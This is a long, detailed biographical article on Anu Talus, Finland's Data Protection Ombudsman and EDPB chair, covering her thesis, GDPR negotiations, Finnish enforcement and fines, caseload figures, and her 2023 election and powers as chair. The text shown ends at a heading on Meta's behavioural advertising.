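# Anu Talus: Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman and chair of the European Data Protection Board

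## Studies, the Ministry of Justice and the deputy ombudsman's post, up to October 2020

Anu Talus, a Finnish lawyer, has been Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman (*tietosuojavaltuutettu*), the head of the country's data protection authority, since November 2020. Since 25 May 2023 she has also chaired the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, or the Board), where the heads of the national authorities agree on how to apply the EU's data protection rules. The EDPB's *Biography Anu Talus, Chair European Data Protection Board* gives her Finnish title as "Information Commissioner", another translation of *tietosuojavaltuutettu*. Before becoming Ombudsman, she worked for more than ten years at Finland's Ministry of Justice, where she helped negotiate the law she now enforces.

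### The law and its authorities

That law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since 25 May 2018. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, such as a name, a taxi passenger's recorded voice or the position of an employee's van. The GDPR covers both companies and public bodies. Anyone who uses personal data needs a legal basis, which is one of six grounds listed in the regulation (consent is the best known), and must tell people what happens to their data. People can ask to see their data, have errors corrected and, in some cases, have the data deleted.

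Every EU country has an independent data protection authority to enforce these rules. Finland's is the Office of the Data Protection Ombudsman (the Office), which investigates complaints, carries out inspections, advises companies and ministries, and can issue reprimands, orders and fines. The GDPR also set up the EDPB, because one of the reform's main aims was to make the rules work the same way everywhere. Its members are the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions.

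Cross-border cases go through a procedure known as the one-stop shop. One authority, normally that of the country where the company has its main European base, leads the case and drafts a decision, and the other authorities concerned can object to the draft. If they cannot agree, the Board settles the dispute with a binding decision. It first did so in November 2020, over a data breach at Twitter that affected about 88,700 people. Ireland's authority led the case, and several others opposed its draft. After the Board's ruling, Ireland's authority fined Twitter 450,000 euros, according to *Verksamhetsberättelse 2020* (Dataombudsmannens byrå, 2021), the Swedish edition of the Office's annual report.

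### Studies and dissertation

Talus has a Master of Arts from the University of Vaasa, and a Master of Laws and a Doctor of Laws from the University of Helsinki. When she began her doctorate, people told her that data protection was too narrow a topic for a thesis. Her thesis, *From Simply Sharing the Cage to Living Together* (2019), examines how to reconcile public access to documents with the protection of personal data in European law. She publicly defended it on 30 November 2019, three months after starting as deputy ombudsman.

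The thesis centres on two EU laws that bind the EU's own institutions. Under the Transparency Regulation of 2001, a person can request documents from the European Parliament, the Council or the Commission without giving a reason. But under a separate data protection regulation, the institutions' counterpart to the GDPR, someone who wants another person's data must show why the transfer is necessary. That regulation also contains the principle of purpose limitation, which means that data collected for one purpose generally may not be used for an incompatible one. Many official documents contain people's names, and Talus observed that purpose limitation, read literally, would allow an institution to withhold personal data in every such case, however harmless the data.

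She cited figures to show that the problem also mattered in practice. In 2011 the Commission based 8.9% of its refusals on the protection of personal data, and the share rose to 29% by 2015 and 31.3% by 2018. The Council's figures support her point less well. Its share was also 29% in 2015, but a footnote in the thesis gives 16.8% for first requests in 2017, when the Council relied more often on the need to protect its own decision-making.

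Her main example is a dispute over the minutes of a meeting. Bavarian Lager, a company that wanted to sell German beer in Britain, had complained to the Commission about British rules that tied pubs to particular breweries. Commission officials discussed the complaint with British officials and brewing industry representatives in October 1996. The company had asked to attend but was not admitted, and it later requested the minutes with the names of those present. The Commission released them but blacked out the names of participants who had refused consent or had not replied to its request. The EU's lower court ruled for the company and left data protection law out of the matter. In 2010 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and held that the regulations on data protection and access to documents both apply in full. Applicants seeking personal data must therefore give reasons under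 the data protection regulation, even though the access regulation does not require any.

To resolve the conflict, Talus first distinguishes between rules and principles, following the legal philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Robert Alexy. A rule either applies or does not, whereas a principle can give way in part to another principle. Two rules can therefore conflict even when the principles behind them are compatible. A fundamental right also has a core that may not be limited by balancing it against other rights. On her account, two rights truly conflict only when their cores do, so the answer depends on what belongs in each core.

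Talus places the need for a legal basis in the core of data protection, together with privacy (or, where people hand their data to private companies, control over that data). She argues that national legislators may make exceptions to the rights of access and correction, and to purpose limitation because it is close to the core but outside it. They may not make exceptions to the need for a legal basis, although she concedes in a footnote that the GDPR allows some flexibility where freedom of information is at stake. She defines the core of public access as actually receiving information, above all about people who influence public decisions, and excludes the right to request it without giving reasons. She expected harsh criticism from Finnish colleagues for excluding that right, which is not surprising because Finland values open government highly.

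An institution would handle a request in two steps. First, applicants would state the legal basis on which they intend to use the personal data, but they would not have to give their purpose or their name. The institution would not disclose the data without a legal basis, but it would have to help applicants who did not understand the requirement. It would then consider only the Transparency Regulation's own exceptions, one of which protects privacy. Talus would presume that a legal basis exists where the data concern people in a position to influence public decisions, writing that "There is no right to anonymous decision-making." The basis could be the public interest or legitimate interest, a GDPR ground that allows data use without consent if the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the user's interest.

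Under this test, a beer importer who asked for such minutes would get the names of anyone with influence over the decision, unless disclosure posed a foreseeable danger to that person's privacy or to another protected interest. The participants could not block disclosure by withholding consent. Talus objected to making consent the main route to disclosure because it lets one person decide how another may exercise a fundamental right. But she opposed the Council's practice of releasing documents to everyone at once, arguing that publishing them online invades privacy more than answering a single request.

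It is less clear that the courts would be satisfied if the applicant only named a legal basis. In a case about expert advice to the European Food Safety Authority, the Court of Justice accepted suspicions about the experts' impartiality as a reason for disclosure, but not a general appeal to the public interest. In 2018 the lower court held that transparency does not by itself justify a transfer of personal data. Talus replied that the 2018 case concerned bank records of members of the European Parliament, and that the kind of data matters. That is a fair answer to the 2018 case, but naming a legal basis is still a much weaker justification than the reasons the Court accepted in the food safety case.

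Talus had drafted a clause for the EU institutions' data protection regulation, but while she was finishing her thesis, the EU's legislators dropped the article it was meant for from the new version of 2018. The new version instead contains a duty to reconcile the two rights and a recital under which the institutions' transparency can justify disclosure. Talus welcomed both and offered her test as a way of interpreting them. The wider question has stayed open in Finland too, where Lindroos-Hovinheimo still found the relationship between the Finnish principle of open government and data protection law problematic in a later article, *Yksityisyyttä vai avoimuutta?*

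### At the Ministry of Justice

Work on the GDPR delayed Talus's thesis. When she returned to the Ministry of Justice from a research period in 2012, she meant to finish it within a year. Instead she became Finland's representative in the negotiations on the new regulation, in the Council working party where officials from the member states went through the text. The talks lasted four years, until the EU adopted the GDPR in the spring of 2016. On the last page of the thesis, she wrote that they had taught her that the best compromises leave nobody entirely content.

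She also worked in Brussels as a seconded national expert, an official whom a government lends to the European Commission. Her unit dealt with data protection and international data flows, meaning personal data leaving the EU. Neither the EDPB's biography nor the EDPS's *Anu Talus*, a similar short profile, gives dates for the secondment. It must have taken place before the end of 2019, because she thanks two Commission officials in her thesis for what she learned there.

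The GDPR applies directly in EU member states but left them many choices. In February 2016 the Ministry of Justice set up a working group to decide how Finland should make these choices. According to the EDPB's biography, Talus led the national implementation. In the working group, chaired by Pekka Nurmi, she was a member and one of five secretaries. She rose from EU special expert to legislative counsellor at the ministry in May 2017. After 21 meetings, the group delivered its report in June of that year: Nurmi, Talus and colleagues (2017), *EU:n yleisen tietosuoja-asetuksen täytäntöönpanotyöryhmän (TATTI) mietintö*. It proposed replacing the Personal Data Act of 1999 with a new Data Protection Act.

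The members could not agree on two matters. One was the subject of Talus's thesis, the relation between data protection and the openness of official documents. The other was whether the authority should be able to fine public bodies as well as companies, a choice that the GDPR leaves to each country. Talus, the chair and seven other members were in favour. The seven members who were against came from the organisations that would have had to pay, six from ministries and one from the association of municipalities. The remaining members took no firm position.

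Talus's side set out its reasoning in a joint text, so her own contribution cannot be identified. Nurmi and colleagues recorded the argument that a breach by an authority can do more harm, because people can often refuse to give their data to a company, whereas the law usually determines what an authority may collect about them. They added that punishing an individual official would be misdirected when the organisation itself had decided how to use the data. Fines for public bodies would in any case be capped at 10 or 20 million euros, depending on the type of breach, while the cap for a large company is a share of its worldwide turnover and can reach hundreds of millions.

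Her side lost, and under Finnish law as it stood in 2020, the Office could not fine the state, municipalities or parishes. The Ministry of Justice reopened the question in April 2025 by setting up a new working group (Oikeusministeriö, *Lainsäädäntöhankkeen asettaminen*, 2025).

The Data Protection Act (1050/2018) came into force at the beginning of January 2019, seven months after the GDPR had begun to apply. In *Verksamhetsberättelse 2018 Dataombudsmannens byrå* (2019), the Finnish Parliament's Administration Committee described the interval as very demanding for the Office, which had new duties under the regulation but no national law to supplement it. The working group had wanted to turn the Office into a larger agency with a separate panel for sanctions. The act instead kept the ombudsman and provided for at least two deputies. Talus took one of these new posts.

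### Deputy ombudsman

The government appointed Talus and Jari Råman as deputy ombudsmen in May 2019, and she started in August under Reijo Aarnio, who had been ombudsman since 1997. Råman handled matters involving the police, the armed forces, the courts and other security and justice authorities. Talus led the team for the private sector and for cross-border cases. In the Office's annual report for 2019 (Tietosuojavaltuutetun toimisto, 2020), she listed some of the areas this covered: banks, credit information, debt collection, insurance, telecoms, online shops, social media, games, transport, journalism and elections.

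The Office grew from 31 people at the end of 2018 to 46 a year later, but its workload had grown faster, from 3,957 new cases in 2017 to 10,002 in 2019. The Administration Committee, which heard Talus as an expert in autumn 2019, noted that the Office still had only about half the staff of its Swedish counterpart.

She wrote cheerfully about those first months. A few years earlier, she said, speakers had to begin by explaining the basic terms, but data protection had since become mainstream, and every new law graduate ought to be able to handle it. She also wanted the Office to take a larger part in the EDPB's working groups, so that what she called the very pragmatic Finnish view would be heard there. In 2018 and 2019 combined, Finland was the lead authority in only seven cross-border cases and a participating authority in 213, which probably explains why she cared so much about informal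 contacts with other authorities.

She mentioned two of the first Finnish decisions under the GDPR, one on direct marketing, which drew on a Court of Justice ruling about website cookies, and one on credit scoring. She gave the credit-scoring decision, from autumn 2019, a single sentence. It concerned automated decision-making, with discriminatory elements, in assessing creditworthiness. She did not name the company or specify the kind of discrimination. She also did not say who had signed the decision, though credit was part of her field.

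The better-known case of Svea Ekonomi, a credit company, is a separate one. That order dates from April 2019, before Talus took office, and the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019) attributes it to the ombudsman, who was then Aarnio. He ordered the company to change how it used personal data to judge creditworthiness, and to explain to applicants the logic of its automated decisions and what these meant for them.

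In December 2019 a deputy ombudsman reprimanded the cinema chain Finnkino and ordered it to change how it handled customers' data rights and sent electronic marketing. The Office of the Data Protection Ombudsman did not specify which deputy, but it was probably Talus, who was responsible for private companies.

Neither Talus nor Aarnio could impose a fine alone. In Finland that power belongs to the sanctions board, which consists of the ombudsman, as chair, and the two deputies. The board could start work only once both deputies were in place, in September 2019, and it imposed no fines that year. It imposed its first in May 2020 and had imposed five by the end of the year, all on companies. Because these were collective decisions, they do not show what Talus herself would have done.

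The largest fine, 100,000 euros, went to the postal company Posti. It had not clearly told customers filing a change-of-address notice that they could object to the use and disclosure of their data for direct marketing. This affected 161,000 customers in 2019 alone. The taxi company Taksi Helsinki had to pay 72,000 euros for several failings, including not assessing whether its camera surveillance was a lawful use of personal data and not properly informing customers that it also recorded sound.

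The other three fines were much smaller. Kymen Vesi was fined 16,000 euros for tracking its employees through their vehicles without first assessing the risks to them. A company that the Office of the Data Protection Ombudsman did not name was fined 12,500 euros for asking job applicants about matters irrelevant to the work, such as their health and family. ACC Consulting Varsinais-Suomi was fined 7,000 euros for sending electronic marketing without consent and ignoring people who tried to use their data rights. The five fines total 207,500 euros, a modest sum under a law that allows up to 20 million euros or 4% of turnover for one serious breach. Four of the five were appealed to the administrative court.

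## Data Protection Ombudsman of Finland since November 2020

Finland's government appoints the ombudsman and the two deputies for five-year terms. It chose Talus in August 2020, and she took over on 1 November, as Global Data Review's *Q+A* (2020) reported. Her predecessor, Reijo Aarnio, had retired at the end of October.

The promotion changed her duties. The ombudsman is responsible for the Office's general policy, for cross-border cases and for the EDPB, according to the annual report for 2024 (Tietosuojavaltuutetun toimisto, 2025). Of the two deputies, Heljä-Tuulia Pihamaa supervises the private sector and Annina Hautala the public sector. Finnish news reports may therefore attribute a decision to "the ombudsman" when a deputy signed it.

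### The Vastaamo data breach

On 21 October 2020, eleven days before Talus took over, the psychotherapy provider Vastaamo notified the Office of a data breach. In her foreword to the Office's annual report for 2020, she called it the largest in Finnish history. An intruder had copied the patient database, including therapists' notes on what patients had told them. The intruder first demanded a ransom from the company and published some of the records online, then wrote to individual patients to demand money from them too.

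In December 2021 the sanctions board, by then under Talus, fined Vastaamo 608,000 euros, although the company had gone bankrupt that February. The board found that Vastaamo had not protected the database properly, that outsiders had got into it in December 2018 and again in March 2019, and that the company must have known about the second intrusion at the time. The GDPR requires organisations to report a breach within 72 hours of noticing it, but Vastaamo took about 19 months. In April 2024 a district court sentenced Aleksanteri Kivimäki to six years and three months in prison for the break-in and the extortion. He denied the charges and appealed.

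Talus was otherwise fairly positive about how Finland had handled personal data that year. Critics had called the country's coronavirus debate too legalistic, but she thought this was only a good thing from a data protection point of view. She was glad that the authorities had considered data protection in advance, and cited the contact-tracing app Koronavilkku as something they had managed to build within the rules.

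### Caseload and staff

Talus (2025) gave the figures below in *Tietosuojavaltuutetun toimiston kuuleminen hallintovaliokunnassa*, her slides for a hearing before parliament's Administration Committee. The staff numbers are for the end of each year. The first figure for notifications covers about seven months because the duty to report breaches began on 25 May 2018.

| Year | Cases opened | Cases closed | Breach notifications | Staff |
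|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9,617 | 6,716 | 2,220 | 31 |
| 2022 | 11,095 | 11,868 | 5,445 | 51 |
| 2023 | 13,179 | 13,059 | 6,894 | 51 |
| 2024 | 13,284 | 13,291 | 7,152 | 60 |

The staff nearly doubled between 2018 and 2024, while new cases rose by 38%. But more than half of the new employees arrived before the end of 2020, when the Office had 47 employees. It opened about 10,900 cases that year, or roughly 230 per employee. The ratio rose to almost 260 in 2023 and fell to about 220 in 2024, after extra funding paid for new posts. By this rough measure, the staff workload was about the same in 2024 as when Talus took over.

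Breach notifications account for nearly four fifths of the increase in cases since 2022, and by 2024 they made up 54% of all new cases. An organisation must file one whenever a breach may put the people concerned at risk. The Office of the Data Protection Ombudsman attributed the growth partly to digitalisation and partly to better knowledge of the duty, and said that comparable European countries have similar numbers. Since 2022 its staff have screened notifications for those that need a closer look. In 2024 the Office began to study how far it could automate the work.

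The Office's record on old cases is weaker. When Talus became ombudsman, it was clearing a backlog. It had 2,327 open cases from 2014 to 2018 at the start of 2020 and just over 400 at the end of the year, of which 188 depended on an authority in another country. At the end of 2024, about 1,200 cases from 2018 to 2022 were still open. The number of cases open for at least two years had therefore roughly tripled in four years. However, many of them were again cross-border cases led by another authority, and the Office had reduced its total number of open cases.

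Since January 2024, the Office has had three months either to decide a complaint or to tell the complainant when it expects to decide. If it does neither, the complainant can go to the administrative court. The rule applied to about 3,130 of the cases opened in 2024, and the Office closed most of them within three months.

The caseload then grew faster than the Office had expected. In November 2025 Talus forecast 14,300 new cases for the year, but the annual report published in July 2026 put the total at 15,400, according to MLex's *Nearly half of Finnish data complaints involved personal data breaches, report says* (2026). MLex called all of them complaints, although almost half were breach notifications, which organisations file about themselves. The share of notifications had fallen, and at least 1,500 of the roughly 2,100 additional cases must have been something else. That is worse for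 a short-staffed office than a rise in notifications would have been, because screening and automation probably help less with individual complaints.

### Parliament's answer and a second term

Talus based her case for more resources on this growth and on new duties under EU law. She told the Administration Committee that transfers within the Ministry of Justice's budget would strengthen the Office in 2026. The Office would add about 20 people to its roughly 60 experts during 2025 and 2026, to continue the work the law already required and to handle the new tasks.

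The committee welcomed the recruits. But in Hallintovaliokunta's *Tietosuojavaltuutetun toimiston toimintakertomus 2024* (2025), dated 11 December 2025, it repeated its view from the previous year that resources cannot grow without limit, so the Office has to become more efficient by other means, including new technology. It also asked the Office to look after its staff's wellbeing. Eduskunta's *Tietosuojavaltuutetun toimiston toimintakertomus 2024* (2026) records that Parliament adopted the committee's position on 6 February 2026 and had no remarks on the annual report.

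The accounts for 2024 give the committee's view some support. The Office had planned to spend 6.05 million euros of its operating budget but spent 4.99 million. The underspending may simply reflect the time it takes to fill new posts, but money was evidently not the only limit that year.

Talus appears to have got a second term after her first ended on 31 October 2025. Her slides for the hearing name her as ombudsman. Their cover is dated 21 October, but she must have finished them after her first term ended, because they contain statistics up to 18 November and mention the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's proposals to amend several EU digital laws, which came out on 19 November. The committee's December report also names her as ombudsman, as does a copy of her EDPB biography from August 2026.

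None of these documents mentions a renewal decision or an end date. A full second term would last until 31 October 2030, but that date follows only from the five-year rule and is unconfirmed.

### Larger fines for companies

The sanctions board imposed 23 fines between 2020 and 2024, and they became much larger. The three from 2024 totaled 4.2 million euros, about twenty times the total for the five from 2020.

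The largest of the three fines, 2.4 million euros, went to Posti, which had also received the largest fine in 2020. The company had opened electronic mailboxes in its OmaPosti service for customers who had not asked for them. Customers could not close the mailbox without also losing other services, such as mail forwarding. Some settings were on by default, and one consent box was already ticked.

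Sambla Group, which runs loan comparison services, was fined 950,000 euros. Its customers received personal links to their loan applications, and weak security let outsiders open the links and see details such as income, housing costs, marital status and children. In March 2024, long before the fine, the Office had taken the rare step of banning the company from handling applicants' data in those services.

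The board fined the online shop Verkkokauppa.com 856,000 euros because the company had never decided how long to keep customer account data and required people to open an account to buy anything. In February 2025 the Helsinki Administrative Court left the finding of a violation in place but lowered the fine to about 792,000 euros, holding that the board had used turnover from the wrong year. Sambla's fine was final when the Office published its report, but Verkkokauppa.com's and Posti's were not.

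Appeals can take years. Taksi Helsinki's 2020 fine became final only in May 2024, after the administrative court reduced it and cancelled one of the orders that came with it.

These are collective decisions, like the first fines. The Office of the Data Protection Ombudsman attributed some other 2022 decisions to the ombudsman and not to a deputy, which makes them better evidence of Talus's own approach. In one, she found that Google did not have to remove a search result linking to an opinion piece, because the person had made the information public by taking part in a public debate. That decision became final in 2024. In two others, she found that insurance companies had asked healthcare providers for more health data than they needed, and had no legal basis for using applicants' health data before an insurance contract existed. The administrative court upheld both decisions in January 2024,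 and the cases went on to the Supreme Administrative Court.

### Fines for public bodies

On 30 April 2024 the City of Helsinki reported that someone had broken into its network and accessed data on pupils, their guardians and city employees. The Office could investigate, reprimand the city and give it orders, but it still had no power to fine a public body, however serious the failings.

Talus had been on the losing side when the 2017 working group debated fines for public bodies, and she continued to support them. In her foreword to the 2024 annual report, she called such fines a long-standing goal and their absence a gap that Finland needed to close. The government had by then put the reform in its programme, and in November 2024 the Ministry of Justice asked for comments on a first assessment. The Office replied that officials' personal liability and the criminal law were not enough to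 make public bodies take their duties seriously. It added that all the other Nordic countries can already fine public bodies.

The ministry's new working group started in April 2025, and a draft bill was out for comment by November. The bill would set the same fixed maximum fine for public bodies and for private organisations that carry out public administrative tasks. It would also prevent the Office from imposing fines over the disclosure of personal data in official documents. The ombudsman had proposed this exemption in January 2025, and it relates to the subject of Talus's thesis. Without it, an official who was unsure about a request could avoid all risk of a fine by refusing, which would reduce public access.

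Meanwhile, in a case from June 2026, the Office reprimanded the state agency that handles legal aid, guardianship and debt counselling. Demokraatti's *Tietosuojavaltuutetulta sapiskaa Oikeuspalveluvirastolle* (2026) reported that the agency had checked the credit records of nearly 700 of its officials in 2024 and 2025 without a legal basis. The agency reported the matter itself in November 2025 and said it had destroyed the data. It made the checks before any new law could have applied to them, so the reprimand is not evidence of how far the bill has progressed.

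### Advice on new laws

The Office also tries to influence laws before parliament passes them. In 2024 it gave ministries 55 opinions on legislative projects and parliamentary committees another 35. It had mixed results with the positive credit register, which since April 2024 has collected data on people's loans and incomes for lenders to consult. People could ask the register not to share data they believed to be wrong, but the register could share it anyway. The ombudsman objected that decisions with such large effects on people must rest on correct data. The government revised its bill, partly because of this criticism, but lenders would still get the disputed data, along with notice of the person's request.

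The ombudsman also pointed out that banks and small-loan companies receive the same information from the register and suggested reopening the law so that each lender would get only what it needs.

In October 2024, the Office told parliamentary committees that the latest compromise on an EU proposal against online child sexual abuse material still had serious problems, because it would allow broad, untargeted scanning of private messages. The Office had raised similar concerns a year earlier.

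### New tasks under EU digital and AI law

The EU's Digital Services Act, which sets duties for online platforms and other digital services, has applied in full since 17 February 2024. In Finland, the transport and communications agency Traficom has the main role in supervising the act and shares the work with the consumer ombudsman and the Data Protection Ombudsman. The Data Protection Ombudsman supervises the labelling of political and social advertising, the transparency of online advertising and recommender systems, and the protection of minors on platforms. The act bans, for example, advertising that targets people by their religion or political opinions.

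So far this has meant little extra work. Finnish authorities received 78 complaints under the act in 2024, and only three went to the ombudsman. New EU rules on political advertising will add to the Office's duties. Since 2023 the Office has also received reports under the whistleblower protection law. It received six in 2024, and none led to action.

The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, may matter more. It came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Talus argued in her foreword that a data protection authority always has the power to act when someone builds an AI model from personal data or uses an AI system to handle such data. Where the AI Act overlaps with the GDPR, she wanted Finland to give supervision to the ombudsman, "with appropriate resources". She had an obvious interest in this, since her office would get the money. Still, if supervision of the overlap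 were split, two Finnish authorities might judge the same use of the same data differently.

Talus wrote that AI had dominated data protection seminars and public debate in 2024. Pihamaa reported that it rarely came up in private-sector supervision, but she expected this to change as more of the AI Act began to apply. In the public sector, questions about AI came mainly from schools and day care. The Office advised that education providers must find out whether an application handles personal data before using it, and that pupils should learn what AI services do with their data.

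Talus's slides from November 2025 listed four planned roles for the ombudsman. As a market surveillance authority, the ombudsman would check that certain AI systems in use comply with the AI Act. As a notified body, it would assess some high-risk systems before they are put into use. It would also protect fundamental rights under Article 77, which includes the right to demand documentation of high-risk systems, and would continue as the data protection authority. EU countries had been due to name their supervisors by 2 August 2025, but the ombudsman's new roles were still only planned more than three months later.

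## The 2023 election as EDPB chair and the length of the mandate

Talus was halfway through her first term as ombudsman when she became chair of the EDPB. Andrea Jelinek of Austria, who had chaired the board for the GDPR's first five years, finished her term on 25 May 2023, as did Ventsislav Karadjov of Bulgaria, one of her two deputies. The rules allow a chair to be re-elected once, but Jelinek was not a candidate, and the EDPB gave no reason when it announced the election.

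### The candidates

Three heads of national authorities ran for chair: Talus, Karadjov and Aleid Wolfsen of the Netherlands. They presented their candidacies to the other members at the plenary meeting of 26 April 2023. The EDPB's announcement that day named the candidates but did not describe their plans, so it is hard to tell how those plans differed (EDPB, 2023).

Talus was the outsider on those records. Karadjov had headed the Bulgarian authority since April 2014. According to a profile, *Mr Ventsislav Karadjov*, he had served two terms as vice-chair of the Article 29 Working Party, the Board's predecessor, before the members unanimously elected him deputy chair in May 2018. Wolfsen, the president of the Dutch authority, had been the other deputy chair since May 2019. Talus had run the Finnish authority for two and a half years and had never been a deputy chair. One guess is that her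 four years of negotiating the GDPR counted in her favour.

The closest thing to a programme from Wolfsen dates from four years before the election. In Agence Europe's *Dutchman Aleid Wolfsen elected Vice-President of European Data Protection Board* (2019), he spoke of the Board's responsibility to deliver authoritative guidance and sound advice, a statement general enough for any of the three candidates to have made. He also risked less than Karadjov by standing, because his term as deputy ran until May 2024 whatever the result, while Karadjov's was ending and he was not standing for deputy again.

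### Nineteen votes out of 27

The members spent 24 May on ordinary business, such as guidelines on calculating fines, and the EDPB (2023) agenda for the next day listed only the elections. Talus won in two rounds, with 19 votes out of 27, according to the EDPB press release *Anu Talus elected new Chair of the European Data Protection Board* (2023).

Under Article 73 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the Board elects a chair and two deputy chairs from among its members by simple majority, for five-year terms renewable once. The press release also cites Article 73 for the secret ballot, but that requirement comes from the EDPB's *Rules of Procedure* (2022), which the members write themselves. The Board normally votes openly.

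Each EU country has one vote. A country with several data protection authorities, such as Germany, sends a joint representative. A member who cannot attend may pass the vote to another member. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein also apply the GDPR, and their authorities can speak on every item but cannot vote or stand for chair. The European Commission attends without a vote.

The EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, is a full member. The GDPR restricts its vote only in disputes between national authorities, so there should have been 28 possible votes, one more than the EDPB reported. Linkomies, in *Finland's DP Commissioner Anu Talus elected as Chair of EDPB*, wrote of "27 DPAs" (data protection authorities), which would fit if the EDPS did not vote, but a national authority may equally have been missing. The missing vote did not affect the result, because Talus had 19 votes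 and a majority was 14 of 27 or 15 of 28.

The second round was necessary because none of the three candidates won a majority in the first. The rules do not require the weakest candidate to drop out between rounds. If the second round also fails, the Board has to invite new candidates. The EDPB's press release does not give the first-round result or say how the other eight votes were divided. If 27 members voted both times, nobody can have had more than 13 votes in the first round, so Talus must have gained at least six in the second, evidently from members who had preferred someone else or been undecided.

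The same day, the members elected Irene Loizidou Nikolaidou, the head of the Cypriot authority, to succeed Karadjov as deputy chair. The other candidates were Jekaterina Macuka of Latvia and Zdravko Vukić of Croatia. Vukić replaced Wolfsen as the second deputy chair a year later, according to his own authority, AZOP.

### Five years, unless the national post ends first

A chair's term starts on the day of the election, so Talus's runs until May 2028. If the members re-elected her then, she could stay until May 2033 at the latest.

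Under the EDPB's rules of procedure, the chair's term ends as soon as their term at the national authority does. The GDPR's articles on the Board do not state this, but one could infer it, since the Board chooses its chair from among its members, who are the heads of the national authorities. The provision is in the April 2022 version of the rules, which was still the latest on the EDPB's *Rules of procedure* page in June 2026.

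A chair can also resign, or the Board can dismiss her. Dismissal requires a reasoned proposal from at least a third of the members, followed by a simple majority vote. If a chair leaves early for any of these reasons, the Board holds a new election as soon as possible, and the winner starts a new mandate instead of finishing the old one.

The members elected Talus for 60 months when her Finnish term had only 29 left. If the Finnish government had chosen someone else in autumn 2025, it would also have removed the chair of an EU body that may not take instructions from any government. This is odd, although it would also be odd to have a chair who no longer runs an authority.

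Talus was still chair in late November 2026, when the Datenschutzkonferenz (2026), the conference of Germany's data protection authorities, received her as a guest at its meeting in Bad Herrenalb. A chair cannot stay on after leaving her national post, so this is good indirect evidence that Finland gave her a second term.

Read literally, the rule would end the mandate of any chair whose national term expires, even if her government reappoints her the next day. But the same article refers to the chair's "replacement" as head of the authority, which suggests that the rule was meant for chairs who leave that post. The EDPB biography also dates her time as chair from May 2023 without a break. The Board therefore seems to have treated her mandate as continuous, which leaves its end date at May 2028.

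A full second Finnish term, to October 2030, would cover the rest of her present EU mandate. If she began a second EU mandate in May 2028, she would again have 29 months left in Finland and would need a third Finnish term to remain chair until 2033. Such a long stay would not be new in Finland, where her predecessor, Reijo Aarnio, was ombudsman for 23 years.

According to the EDPB's *Final Minutes 121st meeting* (2026), Talus told members in June 2026 that this was Wolfsen's last in-person plenary as president of the Dutch authority. If Wolfsen had won in 2023, the Board would probably have needed a new chair almost two years early under the rule.

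### What the chair can and cannot do

Article 74 of the GDPR gives the chair three tasks. She convenes the Board's meetings and prepares the agenda, notifies the national authorities of binding decisions in disputes, and makes sure the Board does its work on time. Under other articles she represents the Board and directs its secretariat. The European Data Protection Supervisor provides the secretariat's staff, but for the Board's work they take instructions only from the chair. The staff prepare the meetings and draft the opinions and binding decisions on which the members vote. This probably gives her more influence than her formal tasks alone would, because the other members have national authorities to run and far less help in Brussels.

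The rules of procedure also give the chair some control over timing. In a dispute, the Board's one-month deadline starts only when she and the national authority in charge agree that the file is complete, and she can extend it by another month if the case is complex. She can call a written vote between meetings. She or a deputy can also refer a matter for a binding decision if a national authority refuses to follow certain opinions of the Board.

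The members can limit most of these powers. They can change her draft agenda by majority vote, and any three members with voting rights can suspend a written vote she has called. When she represents the Board, she must keep to its mandate, tell the members about planned outside engagements and report back afterwards. She does not preside over every session, and a deputy chaired the afternoon of the plenary on 4 November 2025, according to the minutes (EDPB, 2026).

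Talus cannot decide a case on her own. The Board is supposed to seek consensus before it votes, and it normally decides by a majority of all members entitled to vote, including those who are absent. A binding decision in a dispute initially needs a two-thirds majority. A tied vote normally counts as a rejection, but if the Board has missed its deadlines in a dispute and the members are evenly split, Article 65(3) of the GDPR gives the chair the deciding vote. Even then, half of the Board has to vote the same way as she does, so a decision against a company is weak evidence of what Talus thinks of the case.

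### First statements as chair

In the press release after her election, Talus warned that parts of the EU's new digital legislation overlapped with the GDPR. She wanted the rules to be coherent and the Board to keep its powers. "Grey areas are in no one's favour", she said, meaning that they help neither the people whose data the law protects nor the businesses that need to know what is legal.

She did not name the laws, but the Digital Services Act is an obvious example, because its limits on targeted advertising overlap with the GDPR. The risk of conflicting rulings is real, though Talus was also defending the position of the body she had just been elected to lead.

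She was much less worried about disagreement among the data protection authorities. In Privacy Laws & Business' *Finnish commissioner Anu Talus appointed as new Chair of EDPB*, she called it normal for them to interpret the law differently, since the dispute procedure exists to reconcile their views. She expected more disputes to reach the Board because it could now deal with more cases, not because of any serious lack of harmony. That explanation holds only if the share of cases that end in a dispute stays about the same, and she is not reported to have given a figure for that share.

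Many of the disputes between national authorities concerned draft decisions by Ireland's regulator, which leads the cases against several of the largest technology companies. The Irish Times' *Disputes among national watchdogs over big tech fines are no problem* (October 2023) reported Talus's view that the disputes were not a problem, but noted that many observers took them as a sign of low confidence in the Irish regulator. One dispute, between the Irish regulator and German and Italian authorities over a 345 million euro fine for TikTok, had taken a year to resolve.

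Swift (2023) reported in *Podcast exclusive*, an MLex interview with Talus, that the Finnish authority had objected to Irish draft decisions four times under her leadership. Those objections fit her claim that disagreement is an ordinary part of the system, but they also mean she was not a neutral observer of these disputes. She told Swift that if she had one philosophy, it was to listen to different views and then reach a conclusion.

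She also said early on that the Board should use all the tools available, including orders to delete data. She had no preference for any particular tool and described deletion as one of the more severe. A deletion order can remove data that a company may have no right to keep, which a fine alone does not do. Talus pointed out that the national authority would have to check that the data were really gone. She also stressed that the Board's secretariat needed enough resources.

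By November 2023 she could explain more clearly how her term would differ from Jelinek's. She told Swift that the Board had spent its early years building the system and explaining a new law to companies, and that she now wanted closer cooperation between the authorities and more emphasis on enforcement. She compared the work to *hiihtää umpihangessa*, skiing through deep snow where nobody has made a track, which is harder but lets you choose the route.

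The data protection authorities had given the European Commission a "wish list" for a law on how they should cooperate in cross-border cases, and Talus was pleased with how quickly the Commission had responded. But she objected to a clause in the proposal under which an urgent decision would apply in only one country, which she said "would take the GDPR backwards".

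## Work and public positions as chair, from May 2023 to December 2026

Talus's public statements as chair are better evidence of her own views than the Board's decisions are, but many come from Board press releases, where she also speaks for the other members.

### Meta's behavioural advertising

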